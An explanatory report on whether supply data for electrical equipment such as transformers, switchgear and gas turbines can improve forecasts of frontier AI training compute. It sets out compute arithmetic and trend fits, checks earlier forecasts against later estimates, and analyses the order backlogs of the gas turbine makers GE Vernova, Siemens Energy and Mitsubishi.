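# Electrical equipment lead times as evidence for forecasting frontier AI training compute

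## How does a training run depend on electrical equipment?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in a computer's format for decimals. A frontier training run, meaning one at or near the largest scale so far, now takes roughly 10^26 FLOP. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that everyone on Earth, each doing one calculation a second, would need about 400 million years to do that many.

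Frontier training compute has grown several-fold a year, and most forecasts use trend extrapolation, which projects that growth forward. But chips need electricity, and the turbines, transformers and switchgear that supply it can take years to arrive. A supply-side forecast starts from what factories, sites and grids can deliver. The question is whether knowing about equipment supply improves a forecast that already uses the trend.

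### From power plant to chip

A gas turbine or other engine spins a generator. A large generator step-up transformer then raises the voltage to suit the transmission grid. Power is voltage times current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. Sending the same power at ten times the voltage therefore cuts the loss in a given line to a hundredth, which is why long-distance lines run at hundreds of thousands of volts. At the other end, a substation transformer lowers the voltage again. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, notes that large data centers need big transformers and high-capacity switchgear, and that some need their own new substation.

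Switchgear consists of the breakers, switches and fuses that control and protect electrical circuits. It is installed at each junction so that operators can cut off a fault or isolate one section for repair. Downstream, smaller distribution transformers step the voltage down again for individual buildings. US law defines these by an input of 34.5 kilovolts or less, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers*.

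Data centers also have a backup supply. When the grid fails, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply immediately take over and carry the load until another source, usually diesel generators, can start. The plans for one Anthropic site include 238 diesel generators, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. On July 22, 2026, after a fault on a 230-kilovolt line, data centers in Northern Virginia moved roughly 3,000 megawatts (MW) off the grid and onto backup, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*.

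Power finally reaches the rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall. A rack that holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as one in an ordinary data center. Voltage falls and current rises along the path to the chip, which runs on less than one volt. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From Grid to Chip* that a one-megawatt rack on the conventional 48-volt supply would have to carry about 20,000 amperes. Designers are moving to 800 volts for that reason.

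Developers can shorten the chain by generating power at the data center. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was planned to use on-site gas power first and connect to the grid later. On-site generation avoids the long-distance lines and the wait for a grid connection, but the site still needs generators, switchgear, and usually transformers.

### Why one missing part can hold up a site

Most of these parts are connected in series, so the power reaching the chips cannot exceed what the lowest-capacity part can carry. A campus with racks and cooling for 1,000 MW but substation transformers for 300 MW can draw only 300 MW until more transformers arrive. This limit affects training sites more than older data centers because training sites concentrate more load in one place. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) describes campuses that put hundreds of megawatts,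 or even several gigawatts (1 GW = 1,000 MW), behind a single substation.

Bloomberg (2026) reported that electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of the cost of a data center. Yet the head of energy and infrastructure at Crusoe, which is building the Abilene site, told Bloomberg that a delay to one item can stop a whole project. *Power, People, Parts*, in the trade magazine Construction Executive, similarly warns that a single late transformer can set back revenue by months. Large campuses open building by building, though, so a late part inside one building delays that building, while a late substation transformer can delay every building it supplies.

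The small share of cost also lets frontier developers avoid shortages by paying more, an option other buyers lack. If electrical equipment is under a tenth of the total cost, paying double for it raises the total by less than a tenth, and a developer with billions of dollars of chips waiting has good reason to do so. An economy-wide shortage may therefore affect the largest AI sites much less than other projects.

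Manufacturers design large power transformers for a particular place in a particular grid, so buyers can't get them off the shelf. Pereira (2026), in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a US Energy Department presentation, reports an average of about 1.3 units per design and a weight of around 400 tons for the largest. *Large Power Transformers*, a Discount PDH course text that reprints an older Energy Department study, describes how they are bought. The buyer vets manufacturers and holds a competitive tender, the winner buys raw materials and builds the unit, and a specialist carrier moves it. Distribution transformers are smaller and far more numerous, but they come in more than 80,000 configurations, so they are hard to mass-produce too.

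Lead time is the time from ordering equipment to its delivery. An order backlog is the equipment that customers have ordered from a manufacturer but not yet received. If a factory fills orders in turn, dividing its backlog by its yearly output gives a rough lead time for the next customer. For example, a factory that has a backlog of 60 transformers and delivers 20 a year has a lead time of about three years. An interconnection queue is the list of projects, either power plants or large users, that have asked to connect to a grid. Its entries are requests rather than purchases, and some are speculative.

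These waits matter because the buildings take less time to construct. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes contractors trying to fit equipment lead times of 24 to 30 months into an 18-month construction schedule. Song and colleagues put data center construction at 18 to 36 months and the grid operators' work at 5 to 10 years. They also report that some finished data centers cannot connect to the grid. In their comparison, a project takes 2.5 years from planning to connection in Dallas and seven years in Virginia.

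### From gigawatts to training compute

Two lines of arithmetic turn a site's power into the size of the training run it could support:

number of chips = facility power ÷ facility power per chip

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × duration

Facility power is the power the whole site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. IT power is the power drawn by the computing equipment alone. Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum computing speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It is well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another.

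A site with 1 GW of facility power, enough for around a million US homes, can support about 340,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each chip has a rated power of 1,200 watts and performs 2,500 trillion operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the server multiplies the chip's draw by 1.53, networking and other IT equipment multiply the result by 1.14, and cooling and losses at peak multiply it by a further 1.4. Together these multiply the chip's draw by 2.44, to about 2.93 kilowatts of facility power per chip.

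At full speed those chips would perform 8.5×10^20 operations a second. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, puts typical utilization in training runs at 30–40%. Many recent frontier runs lasted close to 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. A run of that length would total 2.6×10^27 FLOP at 35% utilization and nearly 3×10^27 at 40%. xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly a fifth as much.

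Compute moves in direct proportion to both utilization and duration. The table gives totals for the same site, in units of 10^27 FLOP.

| Utilization | 100 days | 150 days | 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 35% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 40% | 3.0 | 4.4 | 5.9 |

The case in the right-hand column is possible but unusual. Among the recent large models EPRI lists, Falcon-180B had the longest training run, at 180 days. Competition discourages much longer runs. EPRI cites an estimate that a run of more than 14 or 15 months would do worse than one that started later, with better chips and methods, and finished at the same time.

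Other inputs can change the answer more than utilization does. The easiest mistake is to confuse a site's total power with its IT power. If the 1 GW in a company's announcement is IT power, the site holds 1.4 times as many chips and the run grows to 3.6×10^27. The ratio is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which launched a database of large sites, uses a typical figure of about 1.3. Using SemiAnalysis's "all-in" figure of 1.87 kilowatts per chip, which includes a share of cooling, would raise the total to about 4×10^27. But the 1.87 kilowatts is close to what Epoch AI's factors imply for the server alone, so it probably leaves out some of the power a site must provide at peak. Epoch AI notes in a separate estimate of global chip power that rated power is a maximum rather than a typical draw, but a transformer has to be large enough for that maximum.

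NVIDIA lists 360,000 trillion BF16 operations a second for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, or 5,000 trillion per chip, which is twice the SemiAnalysis figure. NVIDIA's figure relies on sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero and that large training runs seldom use. The newer GB300 has the same listed BF16 rate. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the GB200's theoretical speed, but EPRI doubts that developers will get the full doubling in practice, because less precise numbers can harm training.

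These calculations assume that one run has the whole site to itself. It may not, because companies also use their chips for experiments and inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI judged in 2025 that AI power demand split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. A run on half the site for 100 days would come to 1.3×10^27. The formula therefore gives roughly the largest run that one site could support. A developer's largest run could be bigger, because a run can span several sites, as Google's Gemini runs have.

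### Compute growth when power stands still

The same arithmetic works for growth rates. Operations per second per chip, times utilization, divided by facility power per chip, gives energy efficiency: the useful operations a site gets from each joule of energy. On the GB200 figures, at 35% utilization, that is about 3×10^11. Training compute is then power × energy efficiency × duration, and since the three multiply, so do their yearly growth factors:

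growth in compute = growth in power × growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length

EPRI gives an example with round numbers close to the historical ones. If each year compute grows 4-fold, efficiency improves by 40% and runs lengthen by 26%, power has to grow by 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.27-fold a year. Growth in power then accounts for roughly three-fifths of the doublings in compute.

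If power stopped growing and the other trends continued, compute would still grow 1.76-fold a year, because developers could replace old chips with more efficient ones on the same electrical supply and train for longer. After three years the largest run would be about 5.5 times its starting size, a severe slowdown from the 64 times expected on the original trend. If runs also stopped getting longer, efficiency gains alone would make it 2.7 times its starting size. Power is still growing quickly, however. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

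The identity is true by definition, but it doesn't show how a change in one term affects the others. A more efficient chip may save electricity while power is plentiful, but when power is the limit, developers are likely to use the whole gain for more compute, a possibility EPRI raises. The effect of run length is just as uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, developers might accept slower growth, or they might build bigger clusters faster, which would put more strain on equipment supply.

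Equipment data could help forecast growth in training compute, even though the uncertainties in converting it to compute easily reach a factor of two, which is six months of progress when compute grows fourfold a year. Many of these uncertainties affect every site in much the same way, so they largely cancel in a forecast of growth, but the effect of a delay does not. If late transformers set the largest site back by a year of growth in power, the run it supports will be smaller than the trend implies by a factor of about 2.3.

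The trend already reflects past shortages, since developers kept to it despite any delays. Equipment data can improve on the trend only by showing a change before it appears there. That is at least plausible because lead times are long, so much of the equipment for sites opening in the next few years must already be on order. EPRI projects that training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030, but its projection does not model limits on power supply, and according to the paper it is unclear whether 10 GW runs will be feasible by then.

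## What does trend extrapolation predict, and how has it done?

The compute behind the largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. This growth is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and its regularity is the best argument for trend extrapolation. Growth stayed fast as the field moved from image recognition to language and then to models that reason through a problem before answering. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek matched some leading models with about a tenth of their compute, which started a debate about whether developers would still need so much. EPRI notes that every large US cloud company then announced a substantial increase in AI investment for the year.

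The trend line already reflects past shortages, so a forecaster can extend it without knowing which input is scarce. Someone who studies a single input can easily miss the ways developers get around a shortage.

Extrapolating a trend doesn't show when it will end. EPRI expects the 4-fold annual growth in training compute to slow "almost certainly by the 2030s", because costs and power demand that double every year would rise about 1,000-fold in a decade.

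### How Epoch AI fits its curves

Most of the growth rates in this debate come from Epoch AI, which uses much the same procedure for each. It first selects the frontier cases, which are language models that ranked among the five largest at release for training compute, and only the record-holding site at each date for data centers. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of these values over time. Equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal multiplications, so the slope gives a yearly growth factor. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a yearly factor of 5 for training compute since 2020, and Epoch AI puts the 90% confidence interval at 4 to 6.

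The estimated growth rate depends on how the frontier is defined. EPRI used the ten largest models rather than the five largest, started in 2018, and found that training compute grew 4.2x per year. Over four years, the difference between 4.2x and 5x annual growth compounds to a factor of two.

The fit for sites has only ten data points, starting in August 2024, around the launch of xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. By May 2026 the record had risen from about 80,000 to 760,000 H100-equivalents (one is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip). From these points, Epoch AI estimates growth of 3.3-fold a year. Because it estimates most sites from satellite images, permits and company statements, it also reran the fit 1,000 times with random errors added. Nine in ten results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, equivalent to doubling times of about ten and five months.

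The table lists the main rates. The rate for site power comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The rate for the world's total chip capacity comes from *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a short summary of Epoch AI's data.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5 months |
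| Power per frontier training run | 2018–2025 | 2.2× | 10–11 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| IT power of the largest site | since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Total capacity of all AI chips | since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Capacity of the chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |

These rates are fairly consistent. If computing capacity at the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year and its power grows 2.3-fold, computing per watt must improve by about 43% a year. EPRI reports 40% for leading AI chips, with a confidence interval of 30% to 60%. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because, for most sites, Epoch AI calculates computing capacity from power, using the efficiency of the chips the owner mostly buys. An error in the power estimates would therefore affect both series.

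Training compute has grown faster than the largest site has because runs have also become longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training compute grew 4.8-fold a year, but would have grown only 3.2-fold if every run had lasted the same time. The 3.2-fold rate is close to the growth rate for the largest site, but it comes from a fit to just 19 models, and its interval runs from 2.3 to 4.3.

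### What the trend implies for 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, examined whether training compute could keep growing about 4-fold a year to the end of the decade. On that trend, the largest run in 2030 would use 2×10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch AI estimated the power for such a run from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute as the Llama run, but Epoch AI expected more efficient hardware to cut the power needed 4-fold, 8-bit numbers 2-fold and longer runs 3-fold, or 24-fold in all. The 2030 run would therefore need roughly 200 times the power of the Llama run, or about 6 GW.

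Epoch AI then estimated how large a training run each of four constraints would allow in 2030. The last, latency, is the minimum time that each training step takes. Many steps must happen one after another, so latency limits how many can fit into a run of a few months, however many chips it uses.

| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
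| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments) | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | n/a | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

The study concluded that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP was likely feasible and that power would probably become the limit first, followed by chips. For its central estimate of power, Epoch AI assumed that US data centers would grow from 40 to 90 GW by 2030 and that uses other than AI would take 60 of those 90 GW. If the best-supplied company held a third of the remaining 30 GW and gave 80% of its share to one run, the run would have about 8 GW, compared with the 6 GW it needed. The study added that a developer willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could get much more power if it decided three to five years ahead.

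A year later Epoch AI and EPRI raised the estimate of US AI capacity in 2030 from 30 GW to more than 50 GW. Their joint paper also contains the forecast of 4 to 16 GW for the largest run, which combines two methods. The first extends the past growth in power per run, which was 2.2-fold a year. The second uses the growth identity, dividing 4.2-fold yearly growth in training compute by the growth in hardware efficiency (1.33- to 1.52-fold) and in run length (1.1- to 1.2-fold). The result is growth in power of 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year. This is faster than in the past mainly because Epoch AI and EPRI expect run length to grow more slowly, so that developers need more chips at once.

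Small differences in the yearly growth rate account for most of the forecast's range. Over five years, growth of 2.9-fold a year rather than 2.2-fold makes the result four times as large, which is the ratio of 16 GW to 4 GW.

### How much the fitting window matters

Extrapolating from the data on individual sites, which start in 2024, gives a much higher number. In September 2026 the largest AI data center by power was Colossus 2, with 946 MW of IT power. If the record doubled every ten months, it would reach about 5 GW in September 2028, after 2.4 doublings, and about 26 GW in September 2030. The next table starts from the same 946 MW and applies growth rates that Epoch AI and EPRI fitted to other periods and datasets.

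| Source of the growth rate | Growth per year | September 2028 | September 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.0× | 3.8 GW | 15 GW |
| Ten largest training runs, past 15 years | 2.1× | 4.2 GW | 18 GW |
| Frontier training runs, 2018–2025 | 2.2× | 4.6 GW | 22 GW |
| Largest site, since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 5.0 GW | 26 GW |

The four rates are nearly indistinguishable in data this noisy, yet their projections for 2030 differ by more than 10 GW. The projection also depends on the month. At the fastest rate, the record would be 15 GW in January 2030, inside the range of 4 to 16 GW, but would pass 16 GW within a month or two.

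The comparison with 4 to 16 GW also needs two corrections, one upward and one downward. EPRI's forecast is for facility power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies IT power by 1.2 to 1.4 to get facility power, which would turn 26 GW into 32 to 37 GW. But the forecast is for one training run, which may use only part of a site. A run on half of the site would draw 16 to 18 GW, at or just above the top of EPRI's range.

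Current construction is behind the steepest trend, in which power doubles every ten months. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's database, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, when that trend would give about 3,800 MW. Computing capacity looks somewhat closer to its trend. Epoch AI expects no site to go far beyond Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when two large sites should begin a return to trend. One of these, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, compared with a little over 5 million on the fitted line. That would still be near the bottom of the 90% prediction interval.

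The database includes only projects where construction has begun, and developers can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years. A site that breaks ground in late 2026 could therefore still set the record in late 2028. The 26 GW figure for 2030 is harder to defend. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI concluded that a training run supplied by a single local grid was unlikely to exceed 10 GW, since that was about the total it projected for all data centers in Northern Virginia.

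### Where growth is already slowing

Training run length has the clearest limit of any part of the trend, because past a certain point a developer gains more by waiting for better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that point at about 9 months, with an interval of 6 to 14 months, if hardware and algorithms keep improving at their usual rates. EPRI cites a longer limit of 14 or 15 months. Frontier runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach 9 months around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

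If run length stops growing and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from 4.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year. After three years, the largest run would be less than a third of the size the old trend predicts. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but frontier runs cannot outgrow the world's supply of chips for long. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If its share rose to half and its largest run grew in proportion, that run would be three to five times as large, a one-time gain equal to at most a year of growth at the current rate.

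The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than it was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Growth was exceptional in 2023 because companies were rushing to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Extending the 2023 rate for two years would have overestimated quarterly sales almost sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin. The slowdown alone doesn't show whether shortages of electrical equipment contributed, since weaker demand or limits on chip production would also slow sales.

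If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock of chips will gradually slow to the same rate. Total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that period includes the 2023 boom, so the rate probably overstates future growth. After four years, the stock would be three times as large at 3.3-fold growth as at 2.5-fold.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after training it with roughly 2×10^25 FLOP. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that frontier training compute was growing 4.2-fold a year. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at that rate puts the largest training run at 5.7×10^26 FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4, released that month, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. The growth estimate predates Grok 4, so this is a real success for extrapolation, though it is only a single case.

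Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in mid-2026. Another year of 5-fold growth would have brought the record to 2.5×10^27 FLOP by then. Larger runs may well exist, since developers disclose little about training compute. A shortage of hardware is not a good explanation for the lack of a larger known run, because the largest known site in December 2025 had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 1.4×10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilization.

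*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is a more detailed forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in April 2025. Dean estimated the world's stock of AI chips, the share that the leading company would use, and the part of that share that would go into training. Only some of these steps are extrapolation. Dean extended the past trend in chip efficiency, 1.35-fold a year, but based the growth in chip production, 1.65-fold a year, largely on manufacturers' plans for memory and for the packaging that joins it to the chip. The steps can be checked separately against later estimates.

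| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20.2 million sold |
| Leading company's share, late 2025 | 9% | 10–15% (OpenAI) |
| Largest run by mid-2025 | 10^27 FLOP (May) | 5×10^26 (July) |
| Largest run by early 2026 | 4×10^27 FLOP (February) | 5×10^26, the largest known |

The stock of chips was about 10% larger than forecast, and OpenAI's share was at least as large as Dean expected the leading company's to be. But the largest known training run in early 2026 was only an eighth of the predicted size. Unless a much larger run remains secret, the error must be in the last step, which estimates the size of a single run from a company's total compute. Dean assumed that the company would put 40% of its compute into training and counted all of that 40% toward one model. He called this part of the forecast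 a best guess and was more confident in the estimate of the chip stock.

AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, similarly judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest run. Its best guess was that no leading company had used substantially more compute than OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it described its uncertainty as extremely wide. That guess is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which is more than twice EPRI's rough estimate for GPT-4.5, so even the size of the largest run to date is uncertain. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside check of 53 predictions from the scenario, found that increases in compute were mostly behind schedule. AI Futures Project's next review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), put overall AI progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's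 pace but left out the compute predictions for late 2025, so it does not resolve the disagreement.

Extrapolations of power, by contrast, have been too low. In a study of AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, Epoch AI found that power needs doubled each year and projected that the largest one would need 9 GW in 2030. Counting back from mid-2030 at that rate gives about 0.7 GW in November 2026. The run that produced Grok 3 drew about 150 MW in early 2025, and growth of 2.2-fold a year from there gives 0.6 GW by the same month. By then, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had about 1.04 GW of IT power. The size of the miss is uncertain because Epoch AI's estimates of site power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth only about 80% of the time, and a site can be larger than any run on it.

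Extrapolators have so far tended to underestimate how much capacity companies would build and to overestimate how much of it would go into a single known training run. Better data on electrical equipment could improve forecasts of capacity but would do little to improve forecasts of the share used in one run. Extrapolations are also easier to test against the power of the largest sites, which can be estimated from satellite images and permits, than against training compute, which developers increasingly do not disclose.

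## What can be read from the order books of gas turbine makers?

Gas turbines are the best-documented kind of electrical equipment. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power make most of the large ones. All three regularly publish results for investors and give their backlogs in gigawatts, so a forecaster can compare the backlogs directly with the power a data center needs.

GE Vernova's headline figure also includes slot reservations, which are paid holds on future factory output that are not yet firm orders. In July 2026, GE Vernova (2026) reported 116 GW of gas turbine orders and reservations, up from 100 GW three months earlier, and expected the total to reach at least 125 GW by the end of the year.

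### From a backlog to a delivery date

The basic rule is the division introduced earlier for transformers:

waiting time ≈ backlog ÷ annual output

GE Vernova said it was on track to produce turbines at a rate of 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its 116 GW queue would take 5.8 years to clear, so a customer who joined in mid-2026 would get a turbine in the spring of 2032.

That is too late if output grows, and the company plans output of 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. The forecaster therefore has to add up production year by year until the total reaches the backlog. The table does this for three cases, with 2027 and 2029 interpolated between the company's targets. Each column shows cumulative output from July 2026, in gigawatts.

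| By the end of | Output stays at 20 GW | Output rises to 24 GW and stops | Output rises to 30 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2027 | 30 | 32 | 32 |
| 2028 | 50 | 56 | 56 |
| 2029 | 70 | 80 | 83 |
| 2030 | 90 | 104 | 113 |
| 2031 | 110 | 128 | 143 |
| Total reaches 116 GW in | April 2032 | mid-2031 | February 2031 |

GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). Both estimates that assume rising output fit that date, while simply dividing the backlog by output misses it by a few months.

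Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, reported that GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said the company was "more than halfway" to being contracted for 2031. The 116 GW order book would fill half of the 2031 slots if output stopped at 24 GW, but only about a tenth if output reached 30 GW in 2030. It therefore seems to fit a plan for 24 GW better than one for 30 GW, although the same pattern would appear if some customers had chosen 2031 and left earlier slots open.

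The weakest number in the calculation is the 20 GW a year, which is a production target. A factory producing at that rate should ship an average of 5 GW a quarter, but GE Vernova shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, the backlog would take almost ten years to clear. Shipments vary a lot from quarter to quarter, so one low figure doesn't refute the target.

### The three makers compared

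At the end of June 2026, Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW and expected to deliver 15 to 16 GW in its fiscal year, which ends in September. Dividing the backlog by annual deliveries gives a wait of about four and a half years. Jaffe puts the company's waiting time at about three years, while Womack (2026), in *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog*, reported in April that the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031. These figures may describe different products, since Siemens Energy has recently added capacity for medium-sized turbines and waits can differ between models.

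For Mitsubishi, Jaffe gives a backlog of 35 GW for large turbines in one place and 32 GW in another, up from 23 GW in 2025. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), Javier Cavada, Mitsubishi's head of Europe, the Middle East and Africa, put lead times at five years or more, compared with two years just after the pandemic. Mitsubishi was signing contracts for delivery in 2031 to 2034. Dividing the backlog by five years implies output of 6 or 7 GW a year, but this is only a rough guess because some customers may want late delivery.

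| | GE Vernova | Siemens Energy | Mitsubishi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order backlog, mid-2026 | 53 GW | 69 GW | 32–35 GW |
| Orders plus reservations | 116 GW | 90–100 GW expected by September | not given |
| Annual output | 20 GW (target rate) | 15–16 GW | 6–7 GW (implied) |
| Wait from orders alone | 2.7 years | 4.3–4.6 years | not calculable separately |
| Wait including reservations | 5.8 years | 5.6–6.7 years | not calculable |
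| Wait or delivery date the company gives | 2031 | about three years | five years or more |

GE Vernova's 116 GW includes reservations, but Siemens Energy's 69 GW, which news reports often compare with it, appears not to. On firm orders alone, Siemens Energy has the larger order book. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) estimates Siemens Energy's total commitments at 90 to 100 GW.

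More recent results are available only in dollars or euros, not gigawatts. *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* (Phillips, 2026) reported in October that GE Vernova's total backlog had reached $197 billion, up from $176 billion in July. This total includes maintenance contracts, wind turbines and grid equipment, and it rises with prices as well as volumes, so it could keep growing while gas turbine orders slowed. The title of Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* suggests that they did slow. Siemens Energy also reported a record year in November, but a backlog in euros is a poor basis for forecasting gigawatts for the same reasons.

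### How firm are the reservations?

Of GE Vernova's 116 GW, 63 GW are reservations and 53 GW are orders. The split was almost the same in September 2025, when the total was 62 GW, with 33 GW of reservations and 29 GW of orders, according to Utility Dive's *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows* (2025). If the boom had become more speculative, reservations would probably have grown much faster than orders.

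Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reports that customers converted 10 GW of reservations into orders in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the existing 63 GW of reservations would take about a year and a half to convert. Siemens Energy aims to convert reservations in six to twelve months on average.

Contracts can be conditional. In October 2026 Venture Global, a US exporter of liquefied natural gas, announced a $17.2 billion power deal that named GE Vernova as one of two suppliers. The deal covers "up to 16" gas-fired units and is subject to conditions, according to Scott (2026), in *GE Vernova (NYSE: GEV) And Venture Global Lock In $17.2 Billion Power Deal*. A forecaster who counted all 16 as certain would overstate both future supply to Venture Global and the queue ahead of other buyers.

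Double ordering is harder to detect. A developer that needs 1 GW may reserve 1 GW with each of three makers and later keep only the earliest slot. Until it gives up the other two, the makers' backlogs contain 3 GW for one project. Analysts quoted in The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* warn that double ordering may have inflated the order books. The same article describes utilities that pay for factory slots long before anyone has approved the project.

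None of the three companies publishes an estimate of the overlap, but its effect on waiting times is easy to calculate. If half of GE Vernova's reservations lapsed, the backlog would fall from 116 GW to about 85 GW, and under the company's expansion plan its factories would clear it in early 2030, a year sooner than if none lapsed. A buyer told to expect delivery in 2031 might then be offered an earlier slot. Double ordering therefore makes both the shortage and future demand look greater than they are.

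Changes in the backlog provide a partial check for double ordering because they can reveal cancellations. The backlog at the end of a quarter should equal the backlog at the start, plus new contracts, minus shipments and cancellations. GE Vernova started the second quarter with 100 GW, signed 20 GW and shipped 3 GW, so without cancellations it would have ended with 117 GW. It reported 116 GW. Rounding could account for the whole difference, and cancellations were at most about 3 GW. For Siemens Energy, 60 GW plus 15 GW of new orders minus 6 GW of shipments gives exactly the reported 69 GW. Buyers were not giving up slots in large numbers in mid-2026. This is only weak evidence against double ordering, because buyers with duplicate slots have little reason to release them until a delivery date or a payment is near.

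### How much of it is for data centers?

Gas turbine makers sell worldwide to many kinds of customers and don't regularly publish a breakdown of their backlogs by use. Remarks by Siemens Energy executives are hard to reconcile. According to Womack, Jessica Jensen, a regional sales executive, told a conference in Florida that data center developers accounted for most of the company's new turbine orders. Two months later, the head of investor relations told analysts that data centers were an "important contributor" to a well-diversified business. Jensen may have been describing the US market, where data centers matter most.

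Siemens Energy's forecast for the world market gives a better estimate. The company expects 110 to 120 GW a year, of which 70 to 80 GW is a "base market" that would exist without the AI boom, largely because countries are replacing coal with gas. The remainder is 30 to 50 GW a year, or between a quarter and two-fifths of the total. The forecast seems to cover orders, although S&P Global describes it as covering annual additions. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together plan to produce well under half of the forecast amount, so if it covered additions, other makers would have to supply an implausibly large share.

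The only figure for GE Vernova is older and less reliable. According to the Particle News summary *GE Vernova beats on revenue, reaffirms outlook*, Strazik said in October 2025 that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, held about a third of paid reservations. That share was about 11 GW at the time. The figure excludes turbines that utilities buy to serve data centers, which appear in the order book as utility purchases.

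Exports reduce the share of turbines available to American sites. Cavada named the Middle East and China as the largest markets after the United States, and said Saudi Arabia had placed more turbine orders than any country except the United States. Mitsubishi sold ten large turbines in its latest reported quarter, four for the United States and six for Japan. Strazik mentioned talks in Brazil, Qatar, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and Mexico.

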